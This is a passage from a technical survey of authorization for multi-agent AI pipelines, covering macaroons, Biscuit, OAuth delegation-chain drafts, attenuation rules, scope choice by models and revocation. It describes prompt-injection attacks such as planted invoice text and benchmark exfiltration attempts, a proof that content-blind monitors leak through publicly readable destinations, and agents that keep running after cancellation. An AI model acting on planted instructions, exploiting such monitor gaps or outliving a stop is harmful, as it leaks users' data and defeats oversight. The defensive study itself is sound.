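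When a request arrives, the mail server checks the final hash and then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. An agent that adds "the recipient is anyone" gains nothing, because "the recipient is Alice" still applies. Adding a caveat can't widen a grant, so nobody has to compare two grants to see which is narrower.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as a login service's confirmation that Alice is still logged in. The orchestrator picks a fresh key and encrypts it twice, once for the login service, together with the condition, and once under the macaroon's current hash. If Alice is logged in, the login service uses the fresh key to start its own macaroon, perhaps valid for a few seconds. The report agent then sends both macaroons to the mail server. The mail server can recompute every intermediate hash, so it can decrypt its copy of the fresh key and check the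 login service's macaroon without any relationship with that service.

The main drawback is that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key can forge a macaroon with any caveats. Alice would therefore need separate macaroons for her inbox, the ledger and the mail server if different firms ran them. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, and it doesn't record which agent added which caveat. The mail server could confirm that a request is within limits, but an investigator would learn little about who delegated to whom. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over SPKI/SDSI are efficiency and ease of adoption.

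Biscuit, a token format from a French hosting company, keeps the macaroon's pattern but replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. In its current form, the issuer signs a first block of permissions with a long-term private key. That block also contains a new public key, and the issuer gives the holder the matching private key. To restrict the token, the holder writes a second block containing another new public key, signs it with the private key it received, and passes on the token with only the newest private key. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can verify the first block, then use the public key in each block to verify the next. Removing the last block would require the private key that the previous holder kept.

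Biscuit also gives developers a small logic language for writing restrictions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) criticizes macaroons because a caveat is basically a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. The project moved to the Eclipse Foundation in 2025. Biscuit's signing keys are disposable, so a plain Biscuit still doesn't identify the agent that added a block.

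### From OAuth's list of actors to a checkable chain

*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a 2025 position paper by South, Marro and colleagues, makes the general case. Many of the concrete proposals since then extend OAuth, which online services already use. Their starting point is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A client presents one token to an authorization server, which issues another in return. A service might do this to get a token suited to a second service it needs to call.

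The new token can contain an "act" field, which names the party now acting for the user. That field can contain another "act" field for the previous actor, and so on. The report agent's token would name Alice as the user and the report agent as the current actor, with the finance agent nested inside and the orchestrator inside that. But under the standard, the receiving service must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and the earlier actors are listed only for information.

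The nested entries could hardly limit anything, because they identify agents but leave out what each was allowed to do. Suppose a bug in the authorization server puts ledger:write into the finance agent's token, although the orchestrator never had that permission. The ledger receives a valid token for ledger:write, with Alice as the user and the finance agent as the actor, and accepts the request. It can't detect the error from the orchestrator's nested entry, because that entry contains no permissions.

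*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of records, one for each handover between agents. Each record names the delegating agent, the receiving agent, and the time. It can also include the permissions, a more detailed policy, and a reference to the user's original consent. The authorization server must sign every record. The delegating agent should sign too, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation on its own and an agent can't later deny one it made.

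In this design, an agent requests each delegation from the authorization server. The server confirms that the requested permissions are a subset of the agent's own, and it can pause to ask the user. Liu and colleagues recommend asking when an agent is new to the user, when the operation is risky, or when the task moves to another organisation. Alice might get a prompt before the finance agent hands work to a report agent she has never used.

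The optional fields weaken the design. The receiving service must check that permissions never grow from one token to the next, but it normally sees only the last token. If the records leave out the permissions, the service can't make this check and has to trust that the authorization server did.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes a scheme designed to let the receiving service check everything without calling any server. The service receives the whole chain of tokens, each of which states its permissions, its limits, its position in the chain and the key of the agent that may use it. Every token after the first also contains a hash of its parent, which stops a later holder from presenting a broader grant as the parent.

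The eight checks Asor sets out do not specify whose key must sign the second and later tokens. SPKI's reduction rule settles this point by requiring the subject of one certificate to be the issuer of the next. If an implementation omitted that condition, anyone with a copy of the orchestrator's token could compute its hash and write themselves a child token.

Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Liu and colleagues' draft is at version 00 and expires on 8 December 2026, and Asor's is at version 01 and expires on 7 March 2027. Both front pages name an IETF working group and the "Standards Track", but these labels reflect the authors' hopes and do not mean that a group has adopted the text.

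They also compete with other drafts. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) lets an agent derive a narrower token without contacting a server, and Asor hopes to converge with that design. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain in a web request's header and has the receiving service check every link. A company that builds on any of these drafts now should expect the formats to change.

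### Checking from leaf to root

*AGENTCAP*, whose trust score served as a gate in the previous section, includes a working implementation of such a chain. Its policy engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a budget of calls. An agent that delegates the token signs a new one for the recipient. The new token must cover the same action and resource, its budget and lifetime cannot increase, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall by at least one.

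The gateway in front of the tools starts with the leaf, the token that the acting agent presents. It checks the signature, compares the limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits taken at delegation, and looks for a revocation. It repeats these steps at each hop until it reaches the root token, where it checks the policy engine's signature. The gateway does not reuse earlier results, so it checks the whole chain every time. This took a median of 151 microseconds for a three-level chain, compared with 80 for a single token. In tests by the system's designers, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

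The root of this chain is a token from the policy engine. The token identifies an agent and a session but no user, so an investigator would need separate records to connect the session to Alice.

### Alice's chain, link by link

The invoice example needs three links, here with the fields that an outside mail server would want:

| Field | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signer | Alice | Orchestrator | Finance agent |
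| Subject | Orchestrator | Finance agent | Report agent |
| Permissions | inbox:read, ledger:read, mail:send to Alice | ledger:read, mail:send to Alice | mail:send to Alice |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 18:00 | 18:00 |
| Further hops | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent | none | hash of link 1 | hash of link 2 |

At 15:00 the report agent asks the mail server to send a summary to Alice. It supplies the three links and signs the request with its own key. The mail server works backwards:

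1. **Link 3.** The request's signature matches the report agent's key, which is the subject of this link. The link allows mail to Alice until 18:00, and the email meets both conditions. The finance agent's signature is valid, the parent hash matches link 2, and link 2 contains the same mail permission.
2. **Link 2.** Its subject is the finance agent, the issuer of link 3. It allowed one further hop and link 3 allows none, so the count has gone down. The orchestrator's signature is valid, the hash matches link 1, and link 1 contains both of this link's permissions.
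3. **Link 1.** Its subject is the orchestrator, the issuer of link 2. It allowed two further hops, and the chain has used two. Alice's signature is valid, and her key is on the mail server's own list as the owner of the account.

The mail server sends the email. It needed to know only Alice's key in advance, because each link contains the key for checking the next one.

If the report agent had edited link 3 to add inbox:read, the finance agent's signature would no longer match. If the finance agent had written payments:send into link 3, the signature would be valid, but link 2 would not include that permission. SPKI's rule would ignore the extra permission, whereas Asor's check would reject the whole chain. Neither check would cover a payment made with the finance agent's own company credential, because that request would not involve Alice's chain.

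### What a valid chain proves

A valid chain proves that the holder of each key granted certain permissions to the holder of the next, within the limits Alice originally set. Anyone who stole the orchestrator's key could therefore issue valid grants too.

The chain also doesn't show why an agent delegated or acted, or how well it did the job. Suppose a fraudulent invoice contains the sentence "Tell the customer that our bank details have changed", and the report agent copies the new details into its summary. An authorized agent then emails the details to Alice before 18:00. All three links are valid, but Alice may send money to the fraudster's account.

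A chain can depart from what the user agreed to even when every signature in it is valid. In the longest worked example from Liu and colleagues, a user approves the request "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The assistant then delegates inventory operations, which a field for auditors records as a medium "semantic expansion". Managing a cart may involve checking stock, but the signatures can't show whether it does. In another of their examples, the first record allows only an action called cart_op and the second allows inventory_check, so a checker that compared the two literally would reject the chain.

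*AGENTCAP* is designed to cover part of this gap by separately checking where the details of an action came from. For example, the policy can mark the recipient of a payment as sensitive. The system then blocks the payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as an invoice, and not in the user's request or another trusted source. This applies even if the agent holds a valid token for payments.

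The designers tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from tasks such as banking and booking travel. The share of successful attacks fell from 33 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 46 per cent to 5 per cent with GPT-4o. Without any attack, the share of tasks GPT-5.4 completed fell by 7 percentage points. These results come from single runs under policies that the designers wrote for the benchmark. AgentDojo tests one agent at a time, so the improvement came from the system's other checks on each action, not from delegation chains.

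### Size, keys and disclosure

Checking a chain takes a fraction of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time. The chain's size is a more practical problem. Liu and colleagues estimate 500 to 1,000 bytes per record, so the two handovers between agents in Alice's pipeline would add 1 to 2 kilobytes to the report agent's token. A chain of five hops, their recommended maximum, could add as much as 5 kilobytes. Tokens usually travel in the header of a web request, and many servers reject headers above 8 kilobytes. The authorization server could store the chain and put only a reference in the token, but the receiving service would then have to fetch the chain before checking it. Macaroons grow more slowly, since each new hash replaces the last and only the text of the caveats accumulates.

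Managing keys probably takes more work than any other part of a signed delegation chain. Every agent that signs grants needs a private key, and the runtime has to keep that key out of the model's input, where planted text could cause the model to reveal it. Whoever checks the chain needs a reliable way to find each agent's public key. Liu and colleagues warn that one stolen identity is especially dangerous in a long chain, because the thief can use it to start new branches.

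Under the same draft, a chain becomes invalid once the key of any agent in it expires, which complicates the use of short-lived agents. If the finance agent shut down after finishing the bookkeeping and its key expired, the report agent could no longer send the summary. The company would have to keep each key valid for as long as any grant depends on it.

A chain also reveals information to everyone who checks it. The outside mail server only has to check whether it may send an email to Alice, but the three links also reveal that her company has a finance agent with access to a ledger, which agents work together, and what each may do. Liu and colleagues note that competitors might find this information useful, and suggest pseudonyms for users and agents. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft,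 allows the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor to be disclosed. With less disclosure, the mail server can verify less itself. If it receives only the report agent's name, it has to rely on the authorization server's assurance that Alice delegated anything.

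## Narrowing authority at each hop

A signature shows that nobody has altered a grant, but a checker also needs an exact test for whether one grant is narrower than another. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) defines such a test for systems of language-model agents. Its reference monitor keeps every grant in a table that the agents cannot edit, so the grants need no signatures.

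### The attenuation relation

A grant in DelegateGuard has seven fields:

- **Holder:** the agent that may use the grant.
- **Purpose:** a path such as invoices/summary.
- **Data labels:** the kinds of data the holder may handle.
- **Operations:** what the holder may do, such as read, transform, transmit or delegate.
- **Destinations:** where the holder may send data.
- **Remaining depth:** how many further hops the grant allows.
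- **Revocation bit:** whether someone has withdrawn the grant.

An agent can create a child grant only if the parent grant is active and has a remaining depth above zero. The child must also meet five conditions:

- purpose(child) is the same as purpose(parent) or falls under it
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

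In the invoice example, suppose the finance agent wants to delegate the last step to the report agent. Here are its own grant and two child grants it might request:

| Field | Finance agent's grant | Valid child grant | Invalid child grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | finance agent | report agent | report agent |
| Purpose | invoices/summary | invoices/summary/send | invoices/summary/send |
| Data labels | invoices, ledger | invoices, ledger | invoices, ledger |
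| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit | transform, transmit |
| Destinations | Alice, internal messages | Alice | Alice, supplier |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Revoked | no | no | no |

The valid grant keeps both data labels because the summary contains figures from the invoices and the ledger. The invalid one adds the supplier as a destination, which the finance agent's own grant does not include. The monitor rejects that grant before the report agent does anything, regardless of whether the finance agent added the supplier because of a planted instruction or as a courtesy.

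Only the depth has to fall, so the finance agent could pass on all its labels, operations and destinations and the grant would still be valid. Similarly, *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined one configuration of the coding assistant OpenCode in which a child of the main "build" agent kept permission to edit files and run shell commands. The child lost mainly the ability to update the to-do list and to delegate further.

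### Limiting the damage from a compromised agent

If every hop meets the five conditions, every grant in a chain of any length stays within the root grant, because a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original set. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a result of this kind by induction on the hops.

An attacker who takes complete control of the report agent can use the valid grant above to send Alice a false summary, but not to write to the supplier, open her inbox or make a payment. Even an attacker who controlled all three agents could not use Alice's grants to do anything outside the root grant. This limit does not cover the finance agent's own company credential for payments.

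The proof assumes that each credential lists the actual permissions, not just a name such as "finance-basic". Agents can also jointly exceed a numerical limit that each of them obeys. Suppose Alice allows the orchestrator to send ten emails, and it gives three agents a limit of ten each. Each limit is no higher than the orchestrator's, but together the agents could send thirty. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the combined limits of agents working at the same time not exceed what the parent has left.

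Multiplying trust scores gives no comparable bound. The report agent's score of 0.729 may be a fair estimate of the chance that nothing has gone wrong. But if something has gone wrong, the agent can do as much harm as one with a score of 1, unless a separate rule, such as thresholds, ties permissions to scores. If an agent trusts the next one completely, the multiplier is 1 and the score doesn't fall at that hop.

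A similar problem arises when one score combines several safety checks. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a vendor's example that adds three weighted probabilities of danger and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message judged 85 per cent likely to be a request for login details scores 0.38 if the other two checks find nothing, so it gets through. In a test of 174 constructed cases about coding agents, a weighted score with published example weights allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked.

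Once tuned in hindsight, the score gave the same decisions as a rule that requires every check to pass. Zabolotnii shows that the two always agree only if each warning sign has enough weight to block an action by itself, in which case adding the weights together makes no difference. Neither rule can make up for a missing check. On 124 further cases written by another vendor's model, both rules admitted 35 of the 79 attacks.

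### Testing DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their monitor on five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling a meeting, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating a customer record. Each has one legitimate destination for its data. In the contract workflow, for example, a planted clause tells the agent to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting the summary.

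The planted text appears in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. It is meant to make the worker send data out, create a grant wider than its own, or act after the user has cancelled the task. Combining five workflows, three channels and three goals gives 45 attacked instances. Each has a benign control in which the agent makes only the transfer the task requires.

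Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 instances, respectively. The monitor blocked all of these proposals at execution. Llama also completed all five benign tasks, while Qwen completed four and itself declined the fifth. Perfect blocking was expected, because every attack required something the monitor always blocks, but the test does show that the protection works even when a model almost always proposes the attacker's action. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a current frontier model would do the same.

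A longer study used 90 multi-turn runs with Qwen, half of them attacked. The agents worked alone, in a chain or through shared memory. When the monitor refused an action, the agent received the refusal as feedback and could revise its plan once. In one email attack, the agent tried the same outside address again. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 (84.4%) to 9 (20%), and all 45 benign runs finished their tasks with the monitor running.

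All nine leaks came from code review, which had nine attacked runs. The monitor therefore prevented every leak in the other four workflows but none in code review.

In scripted runs of the same workflows, a much simpler defence, a fixed list of permitted destinations, cut the leak rate from 0.73 to 0.20, as DelegateGuard did. But DelegateGuard also blocked ten other attacks, all of which the fixed list let through. In these, the worker acted after the task was cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

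### Leaks through a permitted destination

The code-review agent has to post a comment on a repository, where outsiders can read it. An attacker who controls the agent can put the details of an undisclosed vulnerability into that comment. The agent has permission to handle these details and to post there, so the monitor allows the comment.

Proposition 1 in *DelegateGuard* generalises the problem to any monitor that decides based on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not the content or quantity of the data. If an active grant authorises a destination that outsiders can observe, the monitor will let secret content out through it in at least one possible run.

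The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces its text with a secret, leaving everything the monitor checks unchanged. The monitor must make the same decision, so it permits the secret too, and an outsider reads it. The result shows where a company needs some other defence.

Checking content everywhere can block legitimate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. DelegateGuard let three leaks through, all in code review. A monitor that blocked every message containing a marked secret let none through, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. Those four involved sending confidential data to people entitled to it.

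It therefore makes sense to concentrate content checks on destinations that outsiders can read. In Alice's pipeline, the report agent can write only to her mailbox, so the proposition gives no reason to expect a leak there. That would change if the company also posted the summary on a page its suppliers can see.

### Permitted actions that are dangerous together

An agent with permission to read confidential documents and to send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses this by adding a list of prohibited combinations to each grant. A scope consists of permitted resources R, permitted action types A, permitted data classes D and prohibited combinations X. At each hop, software outside the model combines the parent's scope with a fixed scope for the recipient's role:

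child scope = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each delegation can remove permissions and add prohibitions, but not the reverse. Like SPKI's rule, this rule would drop an extra destination from a request and grant the rest, whereas DelegateGuard would reject the whole request. The software also records which actions the session has already used and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination.

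Muruaga proves that the resources a compromised agent can reach never increase from one hop to the next, provided each agent inherits the budget already spent by the agents before it. These resources may stay the same if the role scopes remove nothing.

To simulate a fully compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs after the agent's first legitimate call. The defence reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75 to 100 per cent, depending on the domain, to zero. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When he removed one prohibited pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of those attempts succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on someone listing every dangerous combination. Attacks that need only one permitted action are harder to stop this way, and 60.4 per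 cent of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks still succeeded.

### Fixed rules for choosing the scope

The attenuation rule limits how wide a child grant can be, but someone still has to choose a scope that fits the sub-task. One option is to use fixed templates written in advance.

DelegateGuard's root grants come from such templates. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how much depended on them by changing the root grant without changing the monitor. Adding one outside web address for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, and the monitor stopped only the other 15, which relied on a cancelled grant. Leaving out the permission to transmit blocked all 45 benign controls.

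*Bounded Agents* better shows how fixed rules affect ordinary use. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo pairings of a user task with an attack, the share of completed user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved those actions. Each of the four domains needed its own configuration, with three to seven prohibited pairs and two to eight longer sequences.

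The rules were also coarse. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against a compromised model, 12 created a calendar event, which the system allowed because it put this in the same "write" category as the action the user wanted.

A role scope can also be too broad for a particular task, because it describes an agent's usual work. If Alice asked only for the invoice totals, the finance agent's standard scope would still include ledger:read whenever the orchestrator had it. Narrowing the grant further requires some judgment about the task.

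### Letting a model choose the scope

An orchestrator has read the request and can, in principle, work out what each helper needs. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models as managers. In 41 workplace scenarios, each manager created helper agents and chose their tools and files. The software let a manager share only files it could access itself, so its grants automatically satisfied the subset rule for files.

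Even so, the managers gave their helpers far more access than they used. The best model, Claude Fable 5, had a file precision of 49.2 per cent, so its helpers opened about half the files they could access. Tool precision for the 11 stronger models was between 67 and 80 per cent. The extra access did not improve task completion. Precision is an imperfect measure, since a helper may open a file it doesn't need or overlook one it does, but such mistakes can't easily explain a gap this large.

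Models can also grant too little authority. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) asked models to write file permissions for 120 terminal tasks. Frontier models often left out permissions the task required while granting others that were unused or sensitive. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then checked each entry.

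Errors of this kind can accumulate over several hops. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 600 attacker-free office tasks, such as preparing a batch of supplier payments without issuing them, and compared two defences. In one, each delegating model wrote a narrower policy for the next agent. In the other, a separate model wrote one policy from the user's original request, and a monitor checked every action against it.

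When policies narrowed at each hop, no unauthorized action took effect. But depending on the models, the monitor blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the required tool calls that agents attempted, and task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating models could not predict what later agents would need. The single policy blocked at most 3.5 per cent of required calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 points, but some unauthorized actions took effect.

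Xu and colleagues tested without attackers, which makes the single policy look better than it might in practice. If every agent can use everything Alice's request permits, an attacker who takes over the report agent can read her inbox. Narrowing at each hop is meant to prevent this, a benefit they did not measure. Their result is still a strong reason not to leave every narrowing decision to the delegating models.

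Training can improve those decisions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) generated examples of well-scoped delegation from written procedures that list the tools and files for each step. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,871 of these examples raised its file precision on ClawArena-Team from 35.4 to 59.5 per cent, its tool precision from 59.9 to 73.3 per cent, and its task completion from 45.0 to 56.6 per cent. In one scenario, the original model gave a legal analyst agent a whole folder of documents and three tools, while the trained model gave it the one relevant file and a tool to read it.

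### When there is no single smallest grant

Even a perfect judge of what a task requires may have to choose between several minimal grants. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) looked for the smallest sufficient grants in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30 to 33 per cent of the tasks generated from Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its office services, had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other, compared with 3.2 per cent of the tasks built from Google's resources.

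Either of two permissions is enough to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data service. One covers 286 operations, 144 of which can change something. The other covers 565, but only 61 of those can change anything. A company might prefer the first if it is worried about leaks and the second if it is worried about damage.

A single privilege number hides such choices. Microsoft ranks its permissions from 1 to 4. For one task, its two minimal options are both level 4, but one gives access to 355 endpoints (functions that a program can call) and the other to 11.

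Xu also gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants and asked them to choose the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions, and the one covering the fewest operations in 74.1 per cent. Choosing from a list is easier than writing a grant from scratch, because every option is already sufficient for the task. The results suggest dividing the work so that ordinary software finds the sufficient grants, a model proposes one, and the person approving it sees the alternatives.

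Some grants will still be too narrow. If the finance agent needs to see an original invoice, it can't add inbox:read to its own grant, but it can ask the orchestrator, which has that permission, for a new grant that includes it. A grant that is too narrow usually becomes obvious when work stops, while one that is too broad may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. For dangerous permissions, it is therefore usually better to grant less at first and make it easy to ask for more.

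## Withdrawing authority

A grant that suits the task when Alice issues it may become too broad before it expires. Her root grant to the orchestrator runs until 18:00, but suppose that at 15:00 she decides to have an accountant write the summary instead. By then the orchestrator has issued a grant to the finance agent, which has issued one to the report agent. All three grants stay valid until 18:00, because her decision doesn't alter their signatures.

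### Ways to end a grant

Short expiry ends a grant without anyone sending a message. Alice's software could issue ten-minute grants and renew them for as long as she wants the work to continue. Once it stops renewing them, every agent loses its authority within ten minutes, even if the software has crashed or the agents are unreachable. But no grant may outlast the one it comes from, so each renewal has to pass down the whole chain, and a fault in the renewal service also stops legitimate work.

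Revocation lists let grants last longer. The issuer regularly publishes a signed list of the grants it has withdrawn, and servers download the list and refuse anything on it. If a new list comes out every hour, a revoked grant may keep working for up to an hour. *A Model of Certificate Revocation* (Cooper, 1999) examines how inefficient the traditional way of distributing these lists is. Every copy of a list expires at the same moment, so all the servers fetch the next one at about the same time. Cooper's alternatives include publishing new lists before the old ones expire, which spreads out the requests, and splitting the list into segments.

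With an online check, the server looks up whether a grant is still valid each time an agent uses it. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but every action needs an extra network call. The server also needs a rule for when the lookup gets no answer. If it refuses the request, an outage stops all work, and if it allows the request, an attacker who can block the lookup can keep using a revoked grant.

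*A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities* (Boneh, Ding and colleagues, 2001) proposes splitting a private key between its user and an online mediator. Neither can sign alone, so nobody can skip the mediator's check. Once the mediator stops taking part, the user can't produce another signature. A mediator with half of the orchestrator's key could stop the orchestrator from issuing new grants after 15:00, but the grant already signed for the finance agent would remain valid.

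Capability systems often put a revocable forwarder in front of the resource. The orchestrator gets a token for a small program that passes its requests on to the inbox, rather than a token for the inbox. When Alice switches the program off, every copy of the token stops working, including any the orchestrator has given away. If each agent has its own forwarder, she can cut off one without affecting the others. This only works if no agent has another route to the inbox.

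When Alice changes her mind, the system has to cancel a whole subtree, meaning a grant and every grant that came from it. *AGENTCAP*'s gateway checks the chain from leaf to root at every request, so a single record that link 1 is revoked is enough for it to reject links 2 and 3 as well. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also covers work in progress. Its control software marks the dependent grants as invalid and notifies the runtimes, which start no new work, cancel or contain actions already under way, and report any agents they can't reach. A log records how long this takes and what the agents finish in the meantime, and a person steps in if it takes longer than a declared limit.

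It also matters who can start a revocation. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) compares schemes for website certificates and counts it as an advantage if website owners can revoke their own certificates without help from a certificate authority or browser maker. Similarly, Alice might not want to depend on the company's authorization server to withdraw a grant she signed herself.

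### What a revocation must settle

A revocation also needs a defined scope. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the possibilities by three choices, which Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, summarise as follows:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the named recipient loses the permission | Global: everyone who got it from the recipient loses it too |
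| Dominance | Weak: the recipient keeps the same permission from other grantors | Strong: the revoker also removes those grants if the other grantors depend on the revoker |
| Resilience | Delete: someone may grant the permission again | Negative: a prohibition overrides any new grant until someone lifts it |

The three choices give eight schemes, and the right one depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and Casini compare an employee who moves to another post with one who has abused her rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions the first employee gave to others and remove those the second gave. If the company replaces the finance agent with a newer version, it could revoke locally and let the report agent finish. With signed chains, the orchestrator would then have to issue the report agent a new grant, because the old chain runs through the revoked link. If an attacker has taken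 over the finance agent, a global revocation with a lasting prohibition is safer.

Dominance matters when an agent has the same permission from several grantors. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) defines one principal's right to delegate as independent of a second principal when an active chain of grants runs from the resource's owner to the first principal without passing through the second. If Alice had also granted mail:send directly to the report agent, with the right to pass it on, that right would be independent of the finance agent.

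Cramer and Casini found that Hagström and colleagues' rules can give different results depending on who acts first. Suppose Alice has granted mail:send directly to both the finance agent and the report agent. She is about to make a strong, global deletion of the finance agent's permission, while the finance agent is about to grant the same permission to the report agent. If Alice acts first, the report agent keeps its permission, but if the finance agent acts first, the report agent loses the permission entirely, including the grant it got directly from Alice. When software agents issue grants within milliseconds of each other, network delay could determine the outcome.

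### Agents that keep running

Stopping a supervisor does not always stop the work it has delegated. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which two users have each authorised the same remote worker. Work for the first user leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled and revokes the token that started it, and the local process exits. All three events suggest that the task has stopped, but the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

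Cancellation in common agent protocols, including the Model Context Protocol, is a request and does not guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. A revoked token may also already have produced a second token, or approved an operation that won't check it again. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) studies the stop controls of agent frameworks. According to Zhu and Wang's summary, the failures Khan demonstrated include orphans that survive a cancellation, "zombies" that survive a timeout, and actions that run a second time.

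Shutting down a worker that two users share would stop the first user's task but also interrupt the second user's. Zhu and Wang's protocol instead assigns each user's authority an epoch number. Revoking that authority advances the number, so nobody can issue new grants under the old one. Each service that can perform a protected action then sets up a fence, a rule that rejects anything still relying on the old epoch. Work that also has valid authority from the second user may continue, but only after the system explicitly switches it to that authority.

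The protocol reports the old authority as stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate, and it never counts a timeout as success. Zhu and Wang ran 17 scripted tests, and all gave the expected result. An action scheduled earlier still went through when the system only sent a cancellation or only changed the epoch, but the services rejected it when fences were in place. No protocol can recall an email that has already been sent, and a provider that offers no way to query or block old work would leave the result indeterminate. The tests involved no real outside providers.

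### Permissions that outlive their sub-task

An agent may also keep a permission that nobody has thought to withdraw. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for a temporary permission that an agent can still use after the sub-task that justified it has ended. In the main example, a coding agent must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, then asks for access to the second file, edits it and runs the tests. Once they pass, the agent no longer needs the second file, but coding agents often keep such access until the whole task ends.

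Santos-Grueiro's reference monitor, PORTICO, works much like a revocable forwarder. A contract written before the task lists what the agent may request. If the monitor approves a request, the agent gets a handle, a reference that only the monitor can turn into an action on a particular file. When the tests pass, the monitor removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and rejects any later attempt to use it. The file's name remains in the model's input but does not give access. Only a trusted event, such as a test that the monitor itself ran, can end a grant. The model can't end one by writing that the sub-task is complete.

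To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. In ten runs with the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B, both systems completed the task and stayed within its scope. When the agent then tried to read the file again, the comparison system allowed all ten attempts and PORTICO allowed none. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, the comparison system allowed all six and PORTICO again allowed none. This difference follows from the design, but the runs also show that the agent didn't need the leftover access to finish its work.

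In other tests, withdrawing authority made the agent less likely to finish its task. On 37 small coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. In a supplementary test on real code repositories, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some grants closed too early, and sometimes the model didn't ask for a new one or had no way to get one.

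PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time. If several agents act at once, the monitor has to recheck the handle immediately before each action. Otherwise, an action it approved just before the grant ended could still take effect afterwards.

### Lowering a trust score instead

A company that relies on trust scores could respond to Alice's change of mind by lowering the orchestrator's score. With the thresholds from the earlier example, a cut from 0.9 to 0.6 would remove all its permissions. The scores of the finance agent and the report agent would fall to 0.54 and 0.486, so they would lose their permissions too. But the score applies to everything the orchestrator does, so if Alice's colleague Ben is using it to book a trip, his task would also stop.

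A smaller cut would remove permissions only in the fixed order of the thresholds, starting with inbox:read, so Alice could not withdraw mail:send alone.

The orchestrator has also done nothing wrong, so a lower score would misrepresent its reliability. Under a rule like *AGENTCAP*'s, normal outcomes would gradually raise the score again. After enough good work for Ben, the orchestrator could regain access to Alice's inbox without her deciding to restore it. Lowering a score makes more sense when the agent is the problem. If an attacker has taken over the orchestrator, the company will want to stop everything it does for every user.

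### Same access now, different answers later

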